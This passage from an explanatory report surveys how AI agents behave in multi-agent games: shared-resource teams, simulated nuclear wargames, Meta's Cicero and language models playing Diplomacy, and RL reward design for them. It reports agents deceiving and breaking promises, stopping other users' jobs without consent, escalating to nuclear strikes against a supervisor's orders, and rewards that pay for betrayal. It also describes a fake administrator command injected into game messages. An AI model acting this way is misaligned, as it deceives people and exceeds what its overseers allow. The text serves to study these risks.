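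The result may not hold for larger models or for games between different models, since the models tested had at most about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and each played only against copies of itself. The effect of later training also varies by stage. Liu and colleagues followed one family of models through seven stages of training and found that a late round of instruction-following training raised cooperation again, though a longer history still hurt cooperation more than it had in the base model.

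In a separate test, the trained models did poorly at distinguishing a last round from a continuing game. The researchers gave them records of past play and told them either that this was the final round or that another was almost certain. Averaged over all versions, contributions to a shared pot were 73.7% in the first case and 73.2% in the second. In a game about restraint in using a common resource, restraint was about 15 points higher when the models expected another round. Asking a model for a single decision can also give a misleading picture of how it behaves in repeated play. In the shared-pot game, models with the further training contributed almost 9 points more than their fine-tuned predecessors when asked once, but about 1 point less over repeated rounds.

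### Bargaining with people and sharing with other agents

Unlike matrix games, *Cooperate to Compete*, the conquest game described earlier, lets players talk. Four players share a map of 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of capturing two particular regions. Players see only their own territories and the ones next to them. Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with another player, but the game doesn't enforce their agreements.

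Forty people played 82 games, each against three models. The researchers then had models play from the same starting positions so that luck with the map would not affect the comparison. According to the abstract, people were significantly less reliable partners than the models, but the detailed results give weaker support for this. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average model kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 77.7%, was clearly more reliable than people. People accepted the first offer without a counteroffer in 56.3% of deals, compared with 67.6% for the average model and 79.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Again, only the difference between people and Gemini was clear.

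Models were more generous than people, promising an opponent troops about six times as often per deal. This helped them little, since people won 41.5% of their games and the average model won 22% from the same positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people. It also shows that a model can keep its agreements and still deceive, because its private reasoning revealed a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the average model.

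The researchers then changed the models' instructions. Over a larger set of starting positions, telling a model to bargain harder raised its win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling it to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. The models told to deceive kept 62.2% of their agreements instead of 70.6%. The models also relied on each other to win, since a model barred from negotiating won only 12.3% of its games. Their usual agreeableness seems to be a default that instructions can change, and training to win this game would probably remove it.

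Agents acting for different people will often need the same resource, even when no one wants a conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested up to five recent models in four settings: a shared computing budget, a fully booked clinic, a group order or trip, and a queue for merging code before a release. Each user's request was easy to satisfy on its own, but the agents could not satisfy all of them.

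The teams did worse than a single agent in every setting. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone. Without messages, the teams achieved 7%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

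GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the agents were making room for more valuable work. Training in an environment that rewarded only the total score would therefore teach agents to interfere, even if the jobs' owners objected.

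Many of the other failures had little to do with conflicting interests. In the group-order setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the request had reached that agent's working text by checkout in only 47–67% of cases. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them unchanged fixed 45.5%. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other, partly because they could still read shared patient notes. Telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day and act on what other callers said raised the success rate of the team that could message from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

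A single agent serving everyone is also a demanding comparison, because it sees every request and has no rival. People with opposing interests might never agree to share one. But the clinic and the group order show that much of the training could be wasted on teaching goodwill to agents that mainly need to read their messages.

### Simulated wars

Unlike these settings, the simulation used by Rivera and colleagues (2024) let agents do serious harm. Off-the-shelf models controlled invented nations that could negotiate trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most of the models occasionally took sudden violent or nuclear action. The same paper describes a 2025 follow-up on 12 newer models. Some of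 them launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

The most detailed recent experiment is in *AI Arms and Influence* by Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games in which the two sides led nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

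Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Claude generally did what it announced when little was at stake, but in nuclear confrontations it usually went further than it had announced. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions.

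GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it rarely reached the level of tactical nuclear use and never won. With one, it reached that level every time and won 75% of games. Payne suggests that training taught the model restraint, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome it. However, the scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines. One deadline scenario, for example, included the warning that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Payne acknowledges that he therefore cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

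The scoring matters even more. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more aggressive action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright if it gained enough territory, and if time ran out, the side with more territory won. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but one side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so a deal could spare Payne's players almost none of the shared losses that make peace worthwhile in Fearon's account. A concession gave the opponent territory and brought nothing in return, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence about whether these models would accept a deal that suited both sides.

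The game only partly determined how the models behaved. In one scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini soon escalated to strategic nuclear threats. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, even as one of them slowly lost ground. Each model also played both sides in Payne's tournament, and its style mostly stayed the same.

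The headline rates also need care, because the 95% covers every action ranked at or above a first tactical strike, including two threats. Claude described one of these threats as "staying below actual nuclear use". An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes the accidents that Payne built into the game. Once a side had taken a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace its choice with one up to three steps more aggressive, never with a milder one. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in the third.

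Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about human crises, because military wargames exist to study how people decide under pressure and models playing each other provide data only about models. That objection doesn't reduce the experiment's value as a test of AI behaviour. Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to what models have read. Published writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less is written about accepting defeat or ending a war early. If that is the cause, practice at de-escalation could supply what the texts lack, though Panda and Reddie themselves suggest that strategists write more about de-escalation.

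Payne told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that he is concerned about models' growing role in advising human strategists. He does not claim that they are about to control nuclear weapons. All 21 of his games had a winner, but other simulations have ended differently. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes model-run conflicts in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining under heavy damage.

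*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test later in 2026, with no contest for territory. It asked eight models to recommend one course of action in each of 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and almost all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. GPT-5.2 was tested both here and in Payne's study.

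These are single recommendations, so they cannot show how a crisis between two models would develop. They were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers on escalation agreed only 43% of the time. Most models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose these options more often.

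The language a model reasons in can affect what it recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests nine models on the last round of a scripted conflict in which only their side has nuclear weapons and a launch wins the game with no risk of retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine chose a move once the same decision was presented as part of an academic game.

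## How did machines learn to play Diplomacy, and did they keep their word?

In Payne's simulated wars, the players had almost nothing to gain from a deal. Diplomacy players need deals, but the rules don't require anyone to keep them, so a program that learns to win has a constant incentive to break its promises.

### The rules

Seven players command Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe with 75 regions. Supply centres are in 34 of the regions, and each centre a player controls can maintain one army or fleet. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. Most games end in a draw, and a common way to score one is to divide the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. A player with ten centres then gets four times as many points as a player with five. The shares always add up to 100%, so the game as a whole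 is zero-sum.

Each turn begins with negotiation, in which players talk privately in pairs about anything they like. They then secretly write orders for all their units and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so one unit cannot dislodge another without support. That support can come from another player's unit, which stays in place and whose order must name the exact move it supports.

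Suppose Russia has a fleet in Sweden, England has one in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the strait between them and Denmark. Germany cannot take Sweden alone, because one fleet against one is a standoff, but with England's support it would win two against one. England might agree to this in return for German help next year. But the Skagerrak also borders Norway, and Germany may have secretly arranged to attack there with Russia's support. England, expecting no danger, has sent its other fleets elsewhere. Its fleet in Norway is ordered to support a German attack on Sweden, but Germany attacks Norway instead and drives the fleet out. England finds out which agreement Germany kept only when everyone reveals their orders.

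### Learning from people, and learning alone

Early Diplomacy programs followed hand-written rules. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) instead trained a neural network, DipNet, on about 156,000 games between people. DipNet played no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their orders. It learned to predict what a person would order in a given position, which was enough to beat the best older programs.

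The researchers then had copies of DipNet play each other, rewarding them for gaining centres and for the final result. The program's overall rating barely changed, but the copies became worse at helping each other. The researchers measured this by counting how many support orders went to another player's unit, and how many of those made the difference between success and failure.

| | Share of support orders that helped another player | Share of that help that made the difference |
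|---|---|---|
| **People, with private messages** | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| **People, without messages** | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| **DipNet, imitation only** | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| **DipNet, after self-play** | 9.1% | 5.3% |

People offered help about equally often with and without messages, but three times as much of it was needed when they could talk. Self-play led DipNet to offer slightly more help, but that help was about half as useful as before. Paquette and colleagues compare this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where simple reinforcement learning fails to find cooperation. Their reward counted a player's own centres, so helping another player take a centre earned nothing unless that player later returned the favour.

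Two years later, in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without any human games. DORA began with random play. In each position it picked some promising orders for every player, estimated how good the resulting positions would be, and computed an approximate Nash equilibrium for that single turn. It played according to that equilibrium and used the results to improve its estimates.

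This worked very well in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. Over 26 games against top human players, DORA averaged 78% of the points after a correction for luck. It didn't matter that DORA had never seen a human play because, as in the coin game, an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is safe against any opponent. But DORA only came near such a strategy. A program that the researchers trained purely to beat DORA won about 86% of its games against DORA's strongest version.

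With seven players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy loses this protection, because the other six can all attack together and no strategy can survive that. A player needs allies, and self-play prepares a program only for allies that play as it does. The researchers tested this by placing one program among six copies of another, where an equally good player would average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

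| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | a second DORA | 7.5% |
| the second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

The second DORA had the same training as the first but started from different random numbers. Each still did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues explain this with support orders. When two allies attack a region, it may not matter which of them moves and which supports, but their choices have to match. Each training run produced its own habits for making these choices. A version that started from human play and kept drawing its candidate moves from human play during training scored 36.3% among six SearchBots.

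### Staying close to human play

Much the same team then looked for a way to play better than people without becoming incomprehensible to them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a program called Diplodocus to maximise its expected score minus a penalty for unusual play:

expected score − λ × (distance from human play)

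A network trained on human games supplies the standard of human play. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the program's distance from that standard, and it grows as the program favours orders to which the network assigns low probability. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for this distance. For fixed expectations about the other players, the best policy gives each order a probability proportional to *τ* × e^(*Q*/λ), where *τ* is the probability that a person would choose the order and *Q* is its expected score.

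Suppose people choose one order 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the rarer order is worth 0.1 more, on a scale where outright victory is worth 1. The program chooses the better order 11% of the time if λ is 1, 23% of the time if λ is 0.1, and almost always if λ is 0.01. Diplodocus assumed a mixture of opponents, some close to human habits and some more calculating, and used a low λ for its own moves, so it could anticipate what people would do and still choose a strong reply.

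The researchers tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one, and the researchers paid them by the hour so that they had no financial reason to collude. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Each Diplodocus average had a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge.

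Three expert players also reviewed some of the games without knowing which program was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with. But they disagreed about the top-ranked version's ability to cooperate, which one rated as low, another as good and the third as very strong. One expert liked the other version partly because an ally could predict what would make it change alliances and exploit that, but also noted that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn. The penalty kept Diplodocus close to human habits, which include betrayal.

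### How Cicero turned plans into messages

Diplodocus could not talk. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played full-press Diplomacy, in which players exchange private messages. In the account by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, it combined a planner similar to Diplodocus with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, further trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. During a turn, it worked as follows:

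1. **Predict the other players' orders.** A network trained on human games estimated what each player would do, given the board and that player's conversation with Cicero. The planner then shifted these estimates towards orders that would benefit the player concerned. Cicero had no separate lie detector. If someone promised a move that was against their interests, this step made the planner less inclined to expect it.
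2. **Choose its own orders.** The planner looked for the orders with the highest expected score against those predictions, with a small preference for orders that fitted the conversation.
3. **Choose an intent for the message.** An intent was a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. Cicero's part was what it currently planned to do. For the other player, it selected the orders that would help Cicero most, from among those that the player might plausibly agree to.
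4. **Write the message.** The language model wrote candidate messages to fit the intent. If the intent had Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, for example, the message might ask for that support.
5. **Filter the candidates.** Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense, and another check looked for messages that contradicted the plan. When the choice of message could noticeably affect Cicero's expected score, a further filter discarded the three worst of eight candidates.

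Cicero replanned after every message it sent or received, and played its latest plan at the end of the turn. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed to England that they stop fighting. If England agreed, Cicero withdrew its fleet and began moving its armies away from the coast. If England refused, Cicero attacked. If England agreed on condition that France leave two important regions undefended, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place.

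The third step was meant to make Cicero honest, since its messages would describe what it planned to do. The language model therefore had to learn from examples in which messages matched plans, but people often lie in Diplomacy. The researchers used another network to infer what each message in the human games proposed, and trained that network only on turns that seemed truthful. To filter out untruthful turns, they estimated how likely a message such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the following turn, and removed the 5% of turns where it was most likely.

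A message that truthfully described an attack would warn its victim, so the final filter discarded some messages that would lower Cicero's expected score. Cicero was supposed to tell the truth about its plans but leave out details if revealing them would hurt its position.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that one of their opponents was a program. It sent 5,277 messages and averaged 25.8% of the points, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. No player said during a game that they suspected they were playing a program, though one did afterwards.

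### The dispute over its honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that their method had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of Meta's researchers also said publicly that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through the records of its games and disagreed. They gave four main examples:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack.
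- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where it had been. Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

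A later post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to talk about cicero*, points out that Meta's article reported none of these incidents. The incidents are selected examples, so they don't establish how often Cicero deceived people, but they do show large gaps in its honesty.

Cicero's design offers an innocent explanation for the second and third examples. Each message reflected Cicero's plan at the time, and Cicero replanned after every later message. It could honestly promise England peace, hear from Germany a few minutes later, and find that attacking England now had a higher expected score. Nothing in the program required it to tell England that the plan had changed.

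Park and colleagues reply that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England after agreeing on the attack with Germany. That order of events does count against a simple change of plan, but Cicero may have made the promise without any planned deception. The planner chose orders only for the current turn. A network that imitated people produced the part of an intent that covered later turns, so Cicero could promise future help simply because a person in its position might have done so. A promise to help if someone invades is also conditional, and need not correspond to any order in the current plan. The check for contradictions also missed some messages. In a test on 1,013 messages from an early version, 20 contradicted the plan, and the check caught about two-thirds of those.

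Cicero's lie about a girlfriend is easier to explain, because people in online games write about their private lives and a model trained on their messages will do the same. The developers had seen Cicero invent such details and blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to make this rarer. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. That could be true even though no part of the program calculated this benefit.

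Whether these cases count as deception depends partly on the definition. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, and they don't require the system to have beliefs or intentions. On that definition, a system is deceptive if it keeps making promises and dropping them when they no longer help it win. The other players are in the same position whether Cicero planned the betrayal or merely failed to prevent it, but the cause matters a great deal to someone trying to build a more honest system.

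Park's general explanation, quoted in Scimex's *Byte-size lies*, is that AI systems deceive because deception turned out to be the best way to do well at the training task. This only partly fits Cicero. Its language model learned by imitation and was never rewarded for a successful lie. Its planner practised without exchanging messages. The planner learned from winning and losing when to attack a neighbour, including one to whom the language model had just promised peace.

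### Cicero against people who knew

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often players broke promises. They ran 24 games in which people filled 69 places and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The human players knew they would face a program and had to guess which opponents were human. They marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also entered their planned orders before negotiation began, so the researchers could see whether a conversation had changed their minds.

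Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it had been no better than the people. To find broken promises, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into game moves and compared those moves with the sender's final orders.

| | Cicero to people | People to people | People to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Messages with a broken promise** | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
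| **Messages the recipient thought were lies** | 14.4% | 7.1% | – |
| **Attempts at persuasion that succeeded** | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |

By this count, Cicero broke promises about half as often as people did. The count includes cases where the sender honestly changed plans, so Cicero wasn't excused for those. But only about half of the messages that the detector flagged were actually broken promises. The detector also looked only for promises of specific moves, which Cicero's design did most to make reliable, and could miss an agreement to be allies. Several of Park and colleagues' examples are promises of peace or future help, which the detector was much more likely to miss. The two studies are therefore compatible, since Cicero may have been more reliable than people about the current turn's moves and still unreliable as an ally.

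People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. Their suspicions were poor evidence, since they recognised only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other. People also admitted telling Cicero 273 lies, about 5.3% of their messages to it, while the 45 lies were about 2.0% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report a sixfold difference, 3.7% against 0.6%, because they calculate both figures as shares of all the messages people sent, and people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

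Cicero's success also seems to have owed little to what it wrote. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, three of the seven players could send messages and four could not. Some of those with messaging could send anything, some could send only messages about moves, and some could send only random messages from old games. The best condition added about 0.2 supply centres, too little to distinguish from chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Talking may matter more when the other players are human. Still, Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's strength is knowing which moves to make and that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

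### What a promise was worth to the planner

The honesty rules in Cicero applied to its messages. Its orders were subject to a different rule, which was to choose whatever maximised

expected score + 0.003 × ln *τ*

where *τ* is the probability that a person who had been through the same conversation would give those orders. This small second term is the only thing in the final choice that favoured keeping a promise. Suppose that, after a promise to England, the network thinks a person would keep it with probability 0.9 and make one particular treacherous attack with probability 0.01. The difference in the second term is 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135. Cicero would therefore break its word for an expected gain of about 1.4 percentage points of score, where an average player gets 14.3. If people often betrayed their allies in similar positions, the price would be lower still.

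The planner also didn't consider how its messages would affect its relationships later in the game, a limitation that Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. A person might keep a promise that weakens their position now in order to have an ally next year. Cicero didn't weigh that benefit, so its honesty depended on its plans staying the same between the message and the deadline.

To keep its word, a program would have to account for its past promises when planning its orders. It could rule out orders that contradict a promise, or subtract a large enough amount from their expected score, and warn the other player before changing course. Each of these would sometimes lose it territory, and opponents who knew the rule could exploit it. If the goal is to win, the designer has to decide how many wins to give up for the sake of kept promises, because otherwise training will lead the program to keep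 them only when that helps it win. Changing the game to make agreements binding would remove that choice.

Cicero won while telling fewer detectable lies about its moves than people do, so this limited kind of honesty is compatible with strong play. This is weaker evidence that honesty does little harm to performance in general, because Cicero won mostly through tactics, and a system that relied on persuasion would have more to gain from lying. The planner's calculations can also help the player receiving a proposal. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's estimates of what moves are worth to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

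## What does a language model learn from Diplomacy today?

Cicero's training never rewarded promises that deceived other players, but a current language model can both write the messages and choose the orders. If a developer trains it on full-press Diplomacy, the same reward shapes both, so a false promise that persuades an ally to leave a centre unguarded can raise the model's score.

### Untrained models at the board

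*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, the software that connects a model to a task, that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. It was first released in 2025. The harness turns the board into text, listing each unit's legal orders, its neighbouring regions, the nearest enemy units and the nearest centres it could take. The model keeps a private diary and rates its relationship with each other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. Players exchange messages for a few rounds and then submit their orders. If a model gives an illegal order, the harness prompts it again, and eventually makes the unit hold its position.

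The researchers compared models by having each play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games stopped in 1925 on the game's calendar. The score was the number of years France survived plus the number of centres it held, with a bonus for winning early, so a France that lasted to the end with 16 centres but did not win would score 41. In the 2025 version of the paper by Duffy and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi-K2 40.6, Qwen3-235B 35.4 and Mistral-Small 31.1. Larger models generally did better, but all of them had trouble with the rules, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of their orders.

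The researchers then tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. One AI judge identified and classified France's promises. A second judge checked whether France kept each promise in its next orders, and counted inaction as a broken promise. Overall, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises.

| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
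|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| **Mistral-Small** | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| **Qwen3** | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand strategy, since they mostly kept the promises that restricted them little. Incompetence could explain much of this pattern too. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but has to write a correct order to keep a promise of support, and the researchers report that untrained models often get support orders wrong. The first column is therefore better evidence of betrayal, because a player can keep a promise not to attack just by not attacking. Kimi-K2 broke almost half of these promises and Gemini less than a fifth. But the judging was rough, since three runs of the judge agreed only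 moderately in a check on 50 messages. The rates also can't be compared with Cicero's 0.8%, which was a share of all its messages.

Another experiment tested persuasion. The researchers set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. To succeed, it only had to get another player to stop rating Turkey as an outright enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy, which achieved very little. Inserting a fake administrator's command into a message succeeded in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lies. Mistral-Small played all the other powers, so the results show how gullible that small model was and may not apply to stronger models.

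Negotiation may also restrain a player. o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as it grew, and it outscored Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 when players could negotiate, compared with 3.1 when they couldn't exchange messages. Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendships made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. If so, that would be an encouraging sign that o3 is disposed to cooperate. But with about 20 games per condition, o3's true score with negotiation could be anywhere from below Kimi-K2's to clearly above it, so it isn't certain that negotiation changed o3's lead.

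Instructions had a much larger effect. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the basic prompt and nine of ten with one that included the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". Any claim about what training adds has to be compared with the effect of changing a few sentences in the prompt.

### What one training run paid for

Good Start Labs, the company behind the harness, later trained Qwen3-235B to play full-press Diplomacy. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) analyses two of the company's runs, one that improved and one that stalled. Each had 25 training steps of 128 games, and the training cost about $30,000. In the successful run, the model always played France against six copies of Grok-4-fast, which were not updated during training.

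The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). The model plays the same situation many times, here 16, and the program compares each game's total reward with the group's average. Training then makes everything the model wrote in a game more likely if the game scored above average, and less likely if it scored below. If a group averages 5 points and one game earns 8, the 3-point difference reinforces every message, order and diary entry in that game equally, whether or not it helped.

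The reward had these parts:

- 1.0 for each supply centre gained, and −1.0 for each one lost.
- 0.2 in every phase for each centre above the three that France starts with.
- 0.02 for each message sent in a movement phase, and −0.05 for each one sent while players were retreating or adjusting their forces.
- −0.1 for each badly formed command to the game software, and −0.5 for a game that exceeded the limit on total text.

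Each game lasted ten phases, a phase being one step of the game's calendar, such as the spring moves. Ten phases cover only the first few years, long before anyone is likely to win.

Suppose France has promised England peace, and England has left a centre undefended. France takes it with six phases still to score, including the current one. It gets 1.0 at once and 0.2 in each of the six phases, for a total of 2.2. If England takes the centre back three phases later, France loses the 1.0 but keeps three of the 0.2 bonuses. If England also captures a centre that France already had, France loses another 1.0 and three more bonuses.

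| What France does | Reward compared with keeping the peace |
|---|---|
| Takes the centre and holds it | +2.2 |
| Takes it, then loses it after three phases | +0.6 |
| Takes it, then loses it and one of its own | −1.0 |
| Takes a centre in the last phase | +1.2 |
| Keeps the peace | 0 |

France gets no reward for keeping a promise. Peace can still increase its reward indirectly, by saving a centre that France would otherwise lose or by freeing its units to expand elsewhere. But betrayal increases France's reward even if the victim later takes back everything it lost, as long as the victim takes nothing more, and in the last phase the victim has no time to retaliate. The message containing the promise earns 0.02 whether or not France keeps the promise. France also doesn't carry a bad reputation into the next game, because its opponents start each game afresh.

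Fifty messages earned the model as much as the immediate reward for capturing a supply centre, and it could write them without risking its position on the board.

### What changed during training

Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, the card published with the trained model, gives averages for the successful run:

| Training step | Reward | France's centres | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 117 |
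| 6 | 4.39 | 4.29 | 140 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 170 |
| 18 | 6.42 | 4.81 | 181 |
| 24 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 221 |

A turn here is one response by the model, which may include several commands. The reward rose by 4.81 points, more than tripling, while France gained only 0.94 extra centres. If the centre counts are from the end of the game, those extra centres account for at most 0.94 × (1 + 10 × 0.2) = 2.82 points, which would require France to have held them from the first phase. The other 2 points or so must have come from messages and avoided penalties, unless France often held more territory for a while and then lost it. Turns per game also nearly doubled, which is consistent with an increase in messages.

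These figures are "training reward, not a benchmark", according to the card. The run included no held-out games to test the model against opponents or positions it had not trained on, and it stopped after 25 of 240 planned updates. The model may have improved at Diplomacy in general, or only at beating Grok-4-fast as France under this scoring.

The centre counts give little evidence of treachery either. Twelve of the 34 centres are unowned at the start, and two of them, Spain and Portugal, are within easy reach of France. A France that ends with just under five centres could therefore have grown without breaking a promise.

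Yan and colleagues had to search thousands of long transcripts to find out how the model's behaviour had changed. They ran the text through a different model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into many features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable pattern, such as royal titles. The researchers looked for features that became more or less active as training went on and grouped the similar ones. They also had language models summarise the games and suggest what had changed.

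The trained model increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence. In one message, it told Austria, "you keep BUD, I keep MUN, and we are at peace", meaning Budapest and Munich. It also took on the persona of Napoleon or an emperor, proposed more formal non-aggression pacts, boasted more about its military strength and issued more ultimatums. Agreeing on spheres can be a cooperative skill, since it gives both sides a border to respect and lets them use their forces elsewhere. It can also be a way to keep a neighbour quiet until the attack. Readers can't distinguish the two from features of the language, because the difference lies in the orders that follow.

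Yan and colleagues tested each suggested change by showing an AI judge two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which came later. They then asked again with the suggestion as a hint. Hints from 26 of the 29 grouped features significantly improved the judge's accuracy, compared with 3 of the 14 suggestions drawn from summaries. In a smaller test with 32 volunteers, people given the hint about spheres of influence chose correctly every time, while people without hints were right 48% of the time. However, each hint received only about 15 answers.

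The design of the test favoured the hints. If a behaviour was supposed to have become more common, the researchers chose the later excerpt from passages that displayed it and the earlier excerpt at random. The hint would then help even if the behaviour had been equally common throughout. It is some reassurance that, for individual features, the average improvement was about the same when they drew both excerpts at random. But that improvement was only 7 or 8 percentage points. The rise of the imperial persona has firmer support, because keyword counts followed the same trend as the features.

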